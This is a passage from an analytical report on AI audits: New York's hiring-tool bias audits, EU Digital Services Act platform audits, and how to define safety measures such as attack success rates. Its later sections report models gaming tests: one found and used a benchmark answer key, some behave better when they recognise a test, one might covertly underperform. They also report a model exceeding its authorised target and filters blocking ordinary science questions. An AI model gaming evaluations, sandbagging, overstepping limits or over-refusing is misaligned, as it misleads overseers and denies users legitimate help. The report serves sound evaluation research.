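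Gerchick and colleagues, who work at the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 they found, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding of 9 low ratios out of 386, because one figure counts audits and the other counts individual ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are low and each audit contains 30 ratios, about half of all audits will include a low one by chance.

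In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1. This is impossible under the city's formula, which divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Auditors had interpreted the rule differently and disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Missing information was an even bigger problem, with 83% of audits lacking the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to whichever group was under examination, compared with 28% if they resembled the other applicants. The first assumption is deliberately extreme, but even the second leaves a lot of doubt about the published figures.

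Some companies still made sweeping claims based on their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants, and none of its published audits recorded a failure. These statements support the sceptics' claim that weak audits reassure people too much, although nobody has measured how many applicants believed them. Auditors have also complained about the law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for the audit software company Eticas, describe problems with the law's data requirements, demographic groups and metrics in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*.

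### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline by calling to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

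The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with audit quality, auditors' independence, the data and the publication of results. The city's reviewers had not used their own formal procedures or consulted the city's technology office.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is not very reassuring because it received so few complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

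Stricter enforcement may now be coming. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money and staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to list the automated hiring tools they use. More inspectors could catch employers that ignore the law, but they can't penalise an employer for a low ratio that the law allows.

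### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOP*). Article 37 requires these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as one of these search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The audit requirement therefore now covers a product built on frontier models.

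Tremau's *The DSA Audits* explains that the rules require reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels accountants use, so auditors must independently verify the platforms' claims.

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that the accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them. X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting.

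Much of the Digital Services Act uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without defining them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, expected auditors to explain what these words require. EY's audit of Facebook instead copied the text of the law as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. Facebook had defined "timely" handling of certain complaints as within 72 hours. The Act also required it to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. EY had agreed in its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, to give no opinions on legal interpretation.

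An auditor can carefully check whether Facebook meets a 72-hour limit without asking whether 72 hours is fast enough to comply with the law. This is the clearest example of the sceptics' objection, because the company wrote the standard that it then passed. FTI did somewhat better in its audit of X. It used readability tests to judge whether the terms of service were in plain language, and it disclosed the benchmark.

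The auditors were especially cautious about algorithms. EY examined some parts of YouTube's recommendation system but gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements. The DSA entitles auditors to all relevant data, including data about algorithms, so lack of access doesn't explain this caution. The detailed rules require tests only where auditors have "reasonable doubts", but Holznagel argues that published research and whistleblower reports about recommendation systems should have given them ample grounds for such doubts.

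### Different verdicts on the same articles

Articles 34 and 35, the vaguest and most ambitious part of the DSA, require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or civic debate. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and seldom whether it had identified the right risks. Even so, they reached different conclusions on the central duties.

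| Platform and auditor | Round | Conclusion on assessing and reducing systemic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, EY | 2024 | None, because the Commission was investigating |
| TikTok, KPMG | 2024 | None, for the same reason |
| X, FTI Consulting | 2024 | Negative on important parts, despite an investigation |
| X, BDO | 2025 | None, because the Commission was investigating |
| Most other platforms, mainly EY, Deloitte and KPMG | 2024 | Positive, or positive with comments |

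Some of these differences may exist because X complied less than the other platforms. But this doesn't explain why FTI could reach a conclusion about X during an investigation when EY and KPMG thought they couldn't for Facebook and TikTok. EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO belong to an industry group that advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases, because the Commission might hold evidence the auditors hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this advice in Article 37.

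X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the regulator's investigation and the uncertainty of the law. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its conclusions. In New York, publishing an audit can expose an employer to a lawsuit. Neither law provides much evidence for the sceptics' worry that audits will shield companies from stronger scrutiny by regulators, though a regulator short of staff could still be tempted to rely on them.

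Auditors also differed on simpler duties. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that audits of eight platforms varied significantly in how they covered the labelling of influencers' advertising. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* likens reading different auditors' findings on recommendation systems to "comparing apples to artichokes", because the auditors had different expectations and used different terms. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, found significant problems in how the auditors of 19 services verified figures that platforms must publish.

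Of the original 19 services, only X and AliExpress switched auditors in the 2025 round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services and reports in its summary that content moderation received the most negative opinions. KPMG itself audits some of these services.

The 2026 reports came out recently. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that people can search with an AI assistant to find audits and the companies' responses across years. This should make it much easier to check whether an auditor's recommendation from 2024 led to any change by 2026, or whether the same auditor applied a different standard to another client.

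### Which failures better definitions would fix

The sceptics are right that vague criteria did a lot of damage under both laws, but some of the worst failures would have happened even with perfect criteria.

| Failure | Would a better measure definition fix it? | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| New York auditors used different comparison groups | Yes | Little |
| The median score had little to do with who got an interview | Yes, by using the employer's actual cut-off | Records of the cut-off |
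| Pooled data could hide one employer's results | Yes, by requiring a separate figure for each employer | Enough applicants per employer |
| Auditors invented test data at random | Yes, by specifying acceptable data | Someone to check |
| Facebook defined "timely" for itself | Yes | A regulator or auditor willing to interpret the law |
| Applicants did not state their race or sex | Partly, by requiring a range instead of a single ratio | Better data |
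| Auditors lacked the vendor's training data | No | Legal duties on vendors as well as employers |
| Employers decided that the law did not cover them | No | A broader scope, or a regulator that checks |
| Auditors withheld conclusions during investigations | No | A clear rule from the Commission |
| The city missed at least 16 potential problems | Partly, since a checklist would help | Trained staff and proactive checks |
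| X ignored its auditor's recommendations | No | Enforcement by the Commission |

Better definitions would make the published results much easier to compare, but they wouldn't reveal the results that employers never published, which may be the worst ones. If employers publish only favourable audits, a more precise formula could even make the misleading published record look more trustworthy.

Coverage is probably the largest problem in New York. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% used software to track applicants. The law does not cover all of that software, but it would be surprising if it covered so little. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that produces a simple score or ranking of applicants, whatever the employer says about how recruiters use it. In the EU, coverage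 is less of a problem because the Commission decides which services are large enough to require audits. The larger problems there are the undefined duties and the auditors' unwillingness to judge them.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of compulsory audits can fairly say that many auditors reported failings. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts adverse or qualified opinions for 18 of the 19 services in the first DSA round. KPMG, which publishes the journal, was one of the auditors, but readers can check the count against the published reports. But a service can receive a qualified opinion for failing a few of its many duties, so the count is compatible with the generous treatment of systemic risk that Albert describes.

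Publication also helped people see what was wrong. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* called the first round the most comprehensive and independent analysis of the big platforms so far. Without that round, outsiders would not know that Facebook tolerates six violations a year before it considers them frequent, a number regulators can now challenge. Most of the critics' evidence, including the ratios above 1 and the missing opinions on algorithms, comes from audits that the law forced companies to publish.

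Wright and colleagues, who are among the strongest critics of Local Law 144, think it may also do some good inside companies by making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. That would reduce bias from algorithms but might not reduce discrimination overall, because the human recruiters who replaced the tools could be more biased.

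Holznagel offers a different defence of letting auditors disagree. If each auditor had to interpret the law and explain its reasoning, the conclusions would vary, but regulators, courts and the public could compare the interpretations and gradually settle on one. This is a good argument for open disagreement in a law's early years, but it doesn't justify the first DSA audits, in which most auditors avoided interpreting the law at all.

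There is less evidence that audits improve with practice. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 New York audit reports from 2023. X's second audit was less informative about systemic risk than its first. The DSA's third round may show more progress, but nobody has had time to study it properly.

The defenders' best argument also depends on publication, which the White House accord doesn't require. Under the accord, assessors report to a committee of the company's board. If the assessors accept the company's own definition of a safe model, as EY accepted Facebook's definition of "timely", no outside researcher will be able to notice.

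## What the definition of a measure must specify

The auditors in New York and the EU often had to fill gaps in the rules themselves, and they filled them differently. CDEI, then the UK government's advisory body on data and AI, had anticipated this problem in *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), which calls for audit standards that cover "what to measure and how". Such standards must give more than a name and a formula for each measure, because two careful firms can test the same agent, give their results the same name and publish figures that differ by a factor of nine.

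### Two firms attack one agent

Suppose two firms test the refund agent. Firm A writes 500 scenarios, such as a customer who forges a manager's approval, and tries each one once. Ten attacks succeed, so Firm A reports an *attack success rate* of 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. Firm B uses the same kinds of scenario but tries each one 10 times and counts a scenario as a successful attack if any try succeeds.

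If every try has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 10 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98^10, so Firm B reports about 18%. But if tries always succeed in 2% of the scenarios and never succeed in the rest, the extra tries change nothing and Firm B also reports 2%.

| How the agent fails | Firm A reports | Firm B reports |
|---|---|---|
| Every scenario succeeds on 2% of tries | 2% | 18% |
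| A tenth of scenarios succeed on 20% of tries, the rest never | 2% | 9% |
| 2% of scenarios succeed on every try, the rest never | 2% | 2% |

The company would want to know which of these agents it has. The last one has a few specific weaknesses, which staff can find and fix. The first resists almost any single attack, but a cheat who keeps trying can succeed with any scenario.

If each try at scenario *i* succeeds independently with probability *pᵢ*, Firm A estimates the average of *pᵢ* and Firm B estimates the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^10. A 2% average for Firm A is then compatible with anything from 2% to 18% for Firm B. Firm A can't narrow that range, because it tried each scenario only once and doesn't know whether the same attack would work again. Firm B's 18% is just as hard to convert to a per-try success rate, since anywhere from 1.8% to 18% of its tries may have succeeded.

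Converting one result into the other requires scenario-level data. If Firm B recorded every try, it can calculate Firm A's measure from the first tries alone. It can also calculate the result for any smaller number of tries. If *c* of *n* tries in a scenario succeeded, the chance that a random *k* of them include a success is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tries from *n*. For example, 2 successes in 10 tries give a 53% chance with 3 tries. This does not work if the attacker learns from each failed try, because the tries are then no longer interchangeable.

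Researchers have published comparisons of success rates that were measured differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported 89% success for its own method of breaking a model's safeguards and 31% for a rival method. The 89% came from the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. With 392 responses, even an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 98% of cases. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent unmodified harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. They had to run new experiments because the logged data wasn't detailed enough.

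Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found a similar problem in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or about 0.2% to 1.2%. Users would care about the rate per response, but nobody can calculate it exactly from the card.

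### The ten fields

A complete definition has ten fields. Leaving any of them out allows a particular kind of error.

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The property, and why the test stands for it | Readers draw conclusions about something the test did not measure |
| The exact system: version, instructions, tools, safeguards on or off | A result for one configuration passes for a result about another |
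| The population of tasks, and how the assessor sampled it | An unusual set of tasks shifts the result, and nobody knows where it applies |
| Elicitation effort, attempts and computing budget | A weak test makes a system look safe |
| The grader and its error rate | Grading mistakes look like differences between systems |
| Refusals, crashes and timeouts | Assessors with identical data calculate different rates |
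| Aggregation | 2% and 18% can describe the same agent |
| Uncertainty | Chance differences look real |
| Pass threshold | Assessors with identical results reach opposite verdicts |
| Date, and events that void the result | People rely on a result after the system has changed |

Official guidance covers much of this list, though mostly for a simpler kind of test. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published draft guidance through its AI centre, CAISI. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the work into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026), which is aimed at outside evaluators. *Best Practice* includes most of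 the ten fields but excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. Firms A and B are therefore doing work that the guidance doesn't directly cover.

Kaur offers a reporting template for attack tests that found no failures. It covers sample sizes and statistics thoroughly but has no row for the safeguard settings, the grader's error rate or the date. An assessor currently has to combine several documents to get a full definition of a measure.

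NIST is also working on more flexible assessments. Its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft method for building tests around an organisation's own goals. This suits a bank that wants to know whether an agent works for its customers. But two banks that each build their own test will not get comparable results unless they also agree on the fields above.

### What the test stands for

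*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks included a definition of what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 53% of the benchmarks included evidence of construct validity.

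A bad choice of test items can make a precise result almost meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also compared 10 prompts about political activities with OpenAI's policy and judged that answering would be a clear violation for one, borderline for seven and plainly allowed for two. A model that answered all 10 would have an attack success rate of 100% on them, even if only one of its answers broke the policy.

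For the refund agent, the property might be how often a dishonest customer obtains a refund that the bank's policy forbids. Payment records show this more directly than the agent's replies, because the agent may write "I have refunded you" without paying, or pay without mentioning it. The definition should also list what the property leaves out, such as leaks of account details, since readers may otherwise assume that an agent that does well on this measure is secure in every way.

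The population of tasks is the full set that the assessor wants to draw a conclusion about, and the sample is the set of tasks it uses in the test. About 12% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew their tasks only from easily available data. One of their examples is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use convenient numbers, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

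Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The prompts in the sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. This is a problem for claims about ordinary use, but it isn't evidence that the prompts differ from real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

Even the phrasing of a task can change the result. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a 24-point gap in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. An assessor who samples mainly questions would therefore measure a different rate from one who doesn't, even if neither made a mistake.

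Publishing the exact tasks makes a test easier to repeat but also lets developers train on them. One solution is to publish the rules for writing tasks and keep the tasks secret. NIST's new evaluation programme uses blind test data for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme will start with models that process images as well as text.

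### Which system, and how hard the assessor tried

A model's name alone does not identify what an assessor tested. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it in November 2026. All had the same underlying model but different safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes a test of whether the model refuses to help users evade the screening of biological orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters off, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

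Both "GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request" and "GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused" therefore accurately described tests that one assessor ran within a few weeks of each other. The production result matters most to ordinary users, but the result without filters matters if someone might steal the model or if a user finds a way past the filters.

A comparison between models must also specify the conditions under which each model was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. The sentence doesn't specify whether Astra also ran without production safeguards. If it ran with them, some of the improvement could come from the safeguards instead of the model.

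The International Network warns that different hosting companies may run the same model with lower numerical precision or less room for long inputs, which can change its abilities. A definition should therefore record the host, as well as the agent's instructions, its tools and how much reasoning it may do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 originally gave the wrong effort setting for the model's best result on one benchmark, so anyone trying to repeat that result would have used "max" instead of "high". Anthropic corrected the setting two days after publishing the card.

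*Elicitation* can make results too low or too high. An assessor who puts in too little effort will miss abilities or weaknesses that a determined user would find. But if an assessor tries 20 versions of an attack and reports the best one's success rate on the same scenarios used to choose it, part of that success is luck. The International Network recommends tuning prompts on one set of tasks and reporting results only from another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final result. It also wants evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded.

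An assessor can check its own skill with a *positive control*, a system known to have the weakness. If Firm A can't get a forbidden refund from a deliberately weakened copy of the agent, its failure against the real agent means little. An assessor also needs to know how often its attacks succeed against an acceptable agent. Suppose an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones. Failure is then nine times as likely with an acceptable agent as with an unsafe one (90% versus 10%). But if the campaign breaks 85% of acceptable agents, failure is only 1.5 times as likely (15% versus 10%), so it is weak evidence of safety. Kaur notes that laboratories often build positive controls but almost never report how well their methods do against them.

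The definition must also specify what counts as one attempt. Kaur argues that when an expert sends 100 messages, each adapted to the previous reply, the whole campaign should count as one trial. If five experts produced Firm A's 500 attacks in this way, the firm would have 5 independent trials instead of 500, and its reported interval would be far too narrow.

### Grading and missing answers

If a second model decides whether an attack succeeded, its mistakes change the measured rate according to a simple formula:

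*measured rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))*

The definition should require the grader's false positive and false negative rates for each system, because overall accuracy isn't enough to compare results. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates average 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader catches 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, but catches 90% and wrongly counts 30% on the second.

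Wrong flags distort results most when real successes are rare. Suppose Firm A's grader catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures. Rearranging the formula gives a true rate of (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1%, so around half of the 10 reported successes are probably mistakes. The problem is worse for Firm B, because the same grader has 10 chances to make a mistake on each scenario. If those mistakes are independent, an agent that never pays a forbidden refund would still appear to pay one in 9.6% of scenarios (1 − 0.99^10).

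A person can fix most of this quickly by checking every reported success, of which Firm A has only 10. Finding the successes the grader missed takes longer, because the person has to check a sample of the other 490.

Some tests don't produce an answer to grade. In one extreme case, Anthropic's filters blocked many science questions before they reached Claude Fable 5, and users got either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, depending on the settings. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus answered the blocked ones. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, and the model fell from 2nd place to 94th. The first score measures the combined service and the second measures how much help a user gets without the backup, so neither measures what Fable 5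 could do alone.

How a measure should count refusals depends on the property being measured. Counting them as failures may make a capable model look harmless in a test of whether it can help make a weapon, while in a test of safeguards a refusal is the desired result.

The definition must also specify how to count attacks that crash or time out. If 10 of Firm A's 500 attacks had succeeded and 40 had timed out, the firm could report a success rate of 2.0% by counting all 500, or 2.2% by leaving out the timeouts. If all 40 would have succeeded without the timeouts, the rate would be 10%. The firm should check whether any payment went out before the timeout, rerun the attack under a rule fixed in advance, and publish how many remain unresolved.

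### Uncertainty and pass thresholds

Only 16% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even among those, the uncertainty may refer to different quantities. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

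If 10 of Firm A's 500 attack scenarios always succeed against the agent and the rest always fail, repeating them will give exactly 2% every time, so there is no sampling uncertainty about the result on that set. But a new set of 500 might contain 6 or 15 scenarios that always succeed. The interval of 1.1% to 3.6% is for the success rate across the wider population of scenarios. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the population it represents.

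NIST's statistical model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, word problems about tables and questions about logical fallacies. The models were more consistent on each table problem than on each fallacy question, but their results varied more from one table problem to another than from one fallacy question to another. The same distinction separates the agents that would give Firm B 2% and 18%, and an assessor can estimate it only with repeated tries at the same question.

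Similar scenarios provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Statisticians estimate the loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of scenarios in each group and ρ is how strongly results within a group are correlated. If Firm A wrote 50 basic attacks and made 10 variations of each, a correlation of 0.1 would give a design effect of 1.9. Its 500 attacks would provide as much information as about 263 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 0.9% to 4.5%. Kaur considers this a useful approximation and recommends a model of the grouped data for formal results.

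A result of zero failures also needs a sample size, since 299 tests without a failure can rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, but not 0.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says more broadly, in a later clarification, that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Comparing two systems takes even more data. Kaur calculates that an assessor needs about 3,700 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 500 scenarios, Firm A could find that an agent fails often, but it couldn't reliably detect that fall between one version and the next.

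The threshold must refer to a particular measure and include a rule for handling uncertainty, like the decision rule that accredited laboratories use. Firm B can't use a limit written for Firm A's measure unchanged, because a single-try limit of 1% could correspond to anything from 1% to 9.6% under Firm B's rule.

Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* argues that no single threshold suits every use, since a medical transcription tool must make fewer errors than one that takes notes in meetings. Kaur suggests basing the required evidence on how harmful a wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds on whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, and thinks releasing the worse model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. It would want odds of 100 to 1 that the model has the lower rate, which takes 915 tests without a failure.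 If the two rates were 0.01% and 0.005%, it would take about 92,000 such tests. For very rare disasters, a firm may do better to look for other kinds of evidence than to test more prompts.

A definition should also say when a result expires. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. Its early finding about refusals was out of date within two weeks because OpenAI had acted on it. The definition should cover both changes to the system that void a result and faults in the test, such as leaked scenarios or a bug in the grader.

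### When a model recognises the test

An assessor may complete every field correctly and still be misled if the model behaves differently during tests. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized that a question looked like part of a benchmark, identified the benchmark, then found and used the answer key. The benchmark was meant to measure research on the web, so in a sense the model had shown great ability, but its score no longer measured what the designers intended.

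Current models often show signs of recognising tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues collect several figures from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. Using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text, Anthropic found signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. For Claude Mythos Preview, *Evaluation Awareness* reports signs of recognition in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, again based on internal activity. Anthropic found recognition that appeared only in internal activity in 6.5% of the model's turns, while the model mentioned it in about 1%.

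Newer models don't necessarily do this less. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did.

Assessors' results are harder to compare when an AI system can recognise that it is being tested, because the measured rate then depends on how realistic each assessor's test is. Suppose the refund agent recognises 60% of Firm A's attacks as tests and never pays in those cases, but pays in 5% of the rest. Firm A measures a success rate of 0.4 × 5%, or 2%. A third firm uses more realistic attacks, of which the agent recognises only 20%, and measures 4%. Real customers who attack the agent succeed 5% of the time. The two firms could get these different results even if they followed the same written definition and graded every attack correctly.

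Vishwarupe and colleagues call the gap between behaviour in tests and in use the *evaluation differential*. In their example, a model schemes against its users in 5% of tests, which is below the limit of 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in real use, the real rate is 25% and the model should have failed. They also prove that an average score can't reveal this gap, however many tests go into it. If half the cases come from tests and half from real use, a model that behaves badly half the time in each setting can get the same average as one that behaves badly only in real use.

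Experiments suggest that recognising a test can cause models to behave better. Models took more covert actions when OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when the researchers added such reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed remarks about testing in open models' reasoning and found at most small effects on the answers.

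An assessor shouldn't dismiss every test that a model recognises as a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that an unusual, high-stakes task may make a model suspect a test even when the task is real. If the same tasks arouse the same suspicion in real use, the test can still predict what the model will do.

A definition should specify how the assessor checks whether a model recognises a test, because different methods give different results. The case study separates *unprompted* recognition, in which the model mentions a test on its own, from *prompted* recognition, in which the assessor asks it to tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and concluded that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind was measured. The assessor should also report results separately for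 attempts the model recognised as tests and those it did not. Ideally, the assessor would also compare the test with similar cases from real use, if the company will share them.

Sometimes it is best to withdraw a result. In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on tests of blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model often said that it was in a test. According to the explanation quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic also didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. A measure's definition could include a rule for such cases, for example that a result is void if the agent mentions a test in more than 5% of attempts. This rule would not catch a model that suspects a test but doesn't say so. According to Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if GPT-6 Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would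 likely be unable to catch it".

### Stopping, recovery and accounting errors

Attack rates fit naturally into a security audit. Resilience and financial audits need other measures, and these can be just as ambiguous.

Partnership on AI and Resaro observe that AI has no universal equivalent of a car's stopping distance. The time it takes to stop a faulty agent is a reasonable candidate for agents that act on their own, but only if everyone agrees when the clock starts and stops. Suppose the refund agent starts paying the wrong people:

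| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The first wrong payment goes out |
| 10:04:00 | A monitor alerts staff |
| 10:06:00 | An employee presses the stop button |
| 10:06:05 | The agent stops |
| 10:07:30 | The last payment already in the queue goes out |

The company could report 5 seconds, the time from the button press to the agent's last action. A bank would probably care more about the seven and a half minutes from the first wrong payment to the last. The best measure for the bank is the time from the first harmful action until no further action takes effect. The company can report the time from the alert to the button press separately, to show whether slow staff or slow software caused the delay.

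The definition must also state the percentile. If 19 drills take 2 minutes each and one takes an hour, the median is 2 minutes and the mean is 4.9. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of stops finish, would be a better measure of bad days for the bank, but 20 drills are too few to estimate it well. An assessor needs 59 random drills to be 95% confident that the slowest takes at least as long as the true 95th percentile. Drills should include nights and weekends, and an agent that never stops must count as a very slow result, not as missing data.

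Recovery time after a model outage has a less obvious end point. The company might switch to a backup model within two minutes and declare the service restored. But if the backup pays forbidden refunds five times as often, the switch has created a new problem for the bank. The clock could start in the first minute when more than 5% of requests fail. It could stop at the beginning of the first 30-minute period in which at least 99% succeed, if the model in use has passed the same attack test as the original. The definition should also specify whether staff must clear the backlog and check for duplicate payments before the clock stops.

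An error rate alone can be nearly useless for automated accounting entries. Financial auditors use *materiality*, the size of a misstatement that could reasonably influence people who rely on the accounts. Suppose an agent posts 100,000 entries worth €50 million and the auditor sets materiality at €500,000. If 100 entries are each wrong by €50, the error rate is 0.1% but the total error is only €5,000. If a single entry is wrong by €600,000, the misstatement is material even though the error rate is only 0.001%.

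The measure should report the total value of errors as well as their number, and its definition must specify whether errors in opposite directions cancel. An agent that overstates some expenses by €400,000 and understates others by the same amount has a net error of zero but a gross error of €800,000. AI agents make this harder because one misunderstanding can produce the same mistake in thousands of entries, so the errors are not independent.

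Auditors can sample individual euros instead of entries, which gives large entries a greater chance of selection. If they check the entries behind 300 random euros and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that overstatements come to less than 1% of the total, or €500,000. That only just meets the threshold, and auditors usually work to a lower figure to leave room for errors they don't find. The method is weak at finding understated entries and can't find entries the agent failed to post, so the auditor needs a separate test that starts from invoices and bank records. Some errors also matter whatever their size, such as those that hide a fraud or turn a loss into a profit.

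### A filled-in specification

The specification below, for the refund agent, requires 10 tries at each of 500 scenarios so that the same data can be used to calculate both Firm A's measure and Firm B's. The extra tries cost more, but a firm with a smaller budget could make three tries per scenario and still learn something about how failures cluster. Experiments are needed to show how closely real assessors would agree after following such a document.

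| Field | Specification for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| **Measure** | Forbidden refunds under attack, version 1.0 |
| **Property** | How often a dishonest customer obtains a refund that the bank's written policy forbids. Excludes data leaks and attacks by staff. |
| **Why the test stands for it** | Scenarios follow fraud attempts from the past year, and success means an actual payment in a copy of the payment system. The assessor compares results with known frauds every six months. |
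| **System** | Agent release 4.2, with the exact model version, host, instructions and reasoning setting on file. Payment and order-search tools on. Input filter and €200 approval rule on. Backup model off. A separate run has the filter off. |
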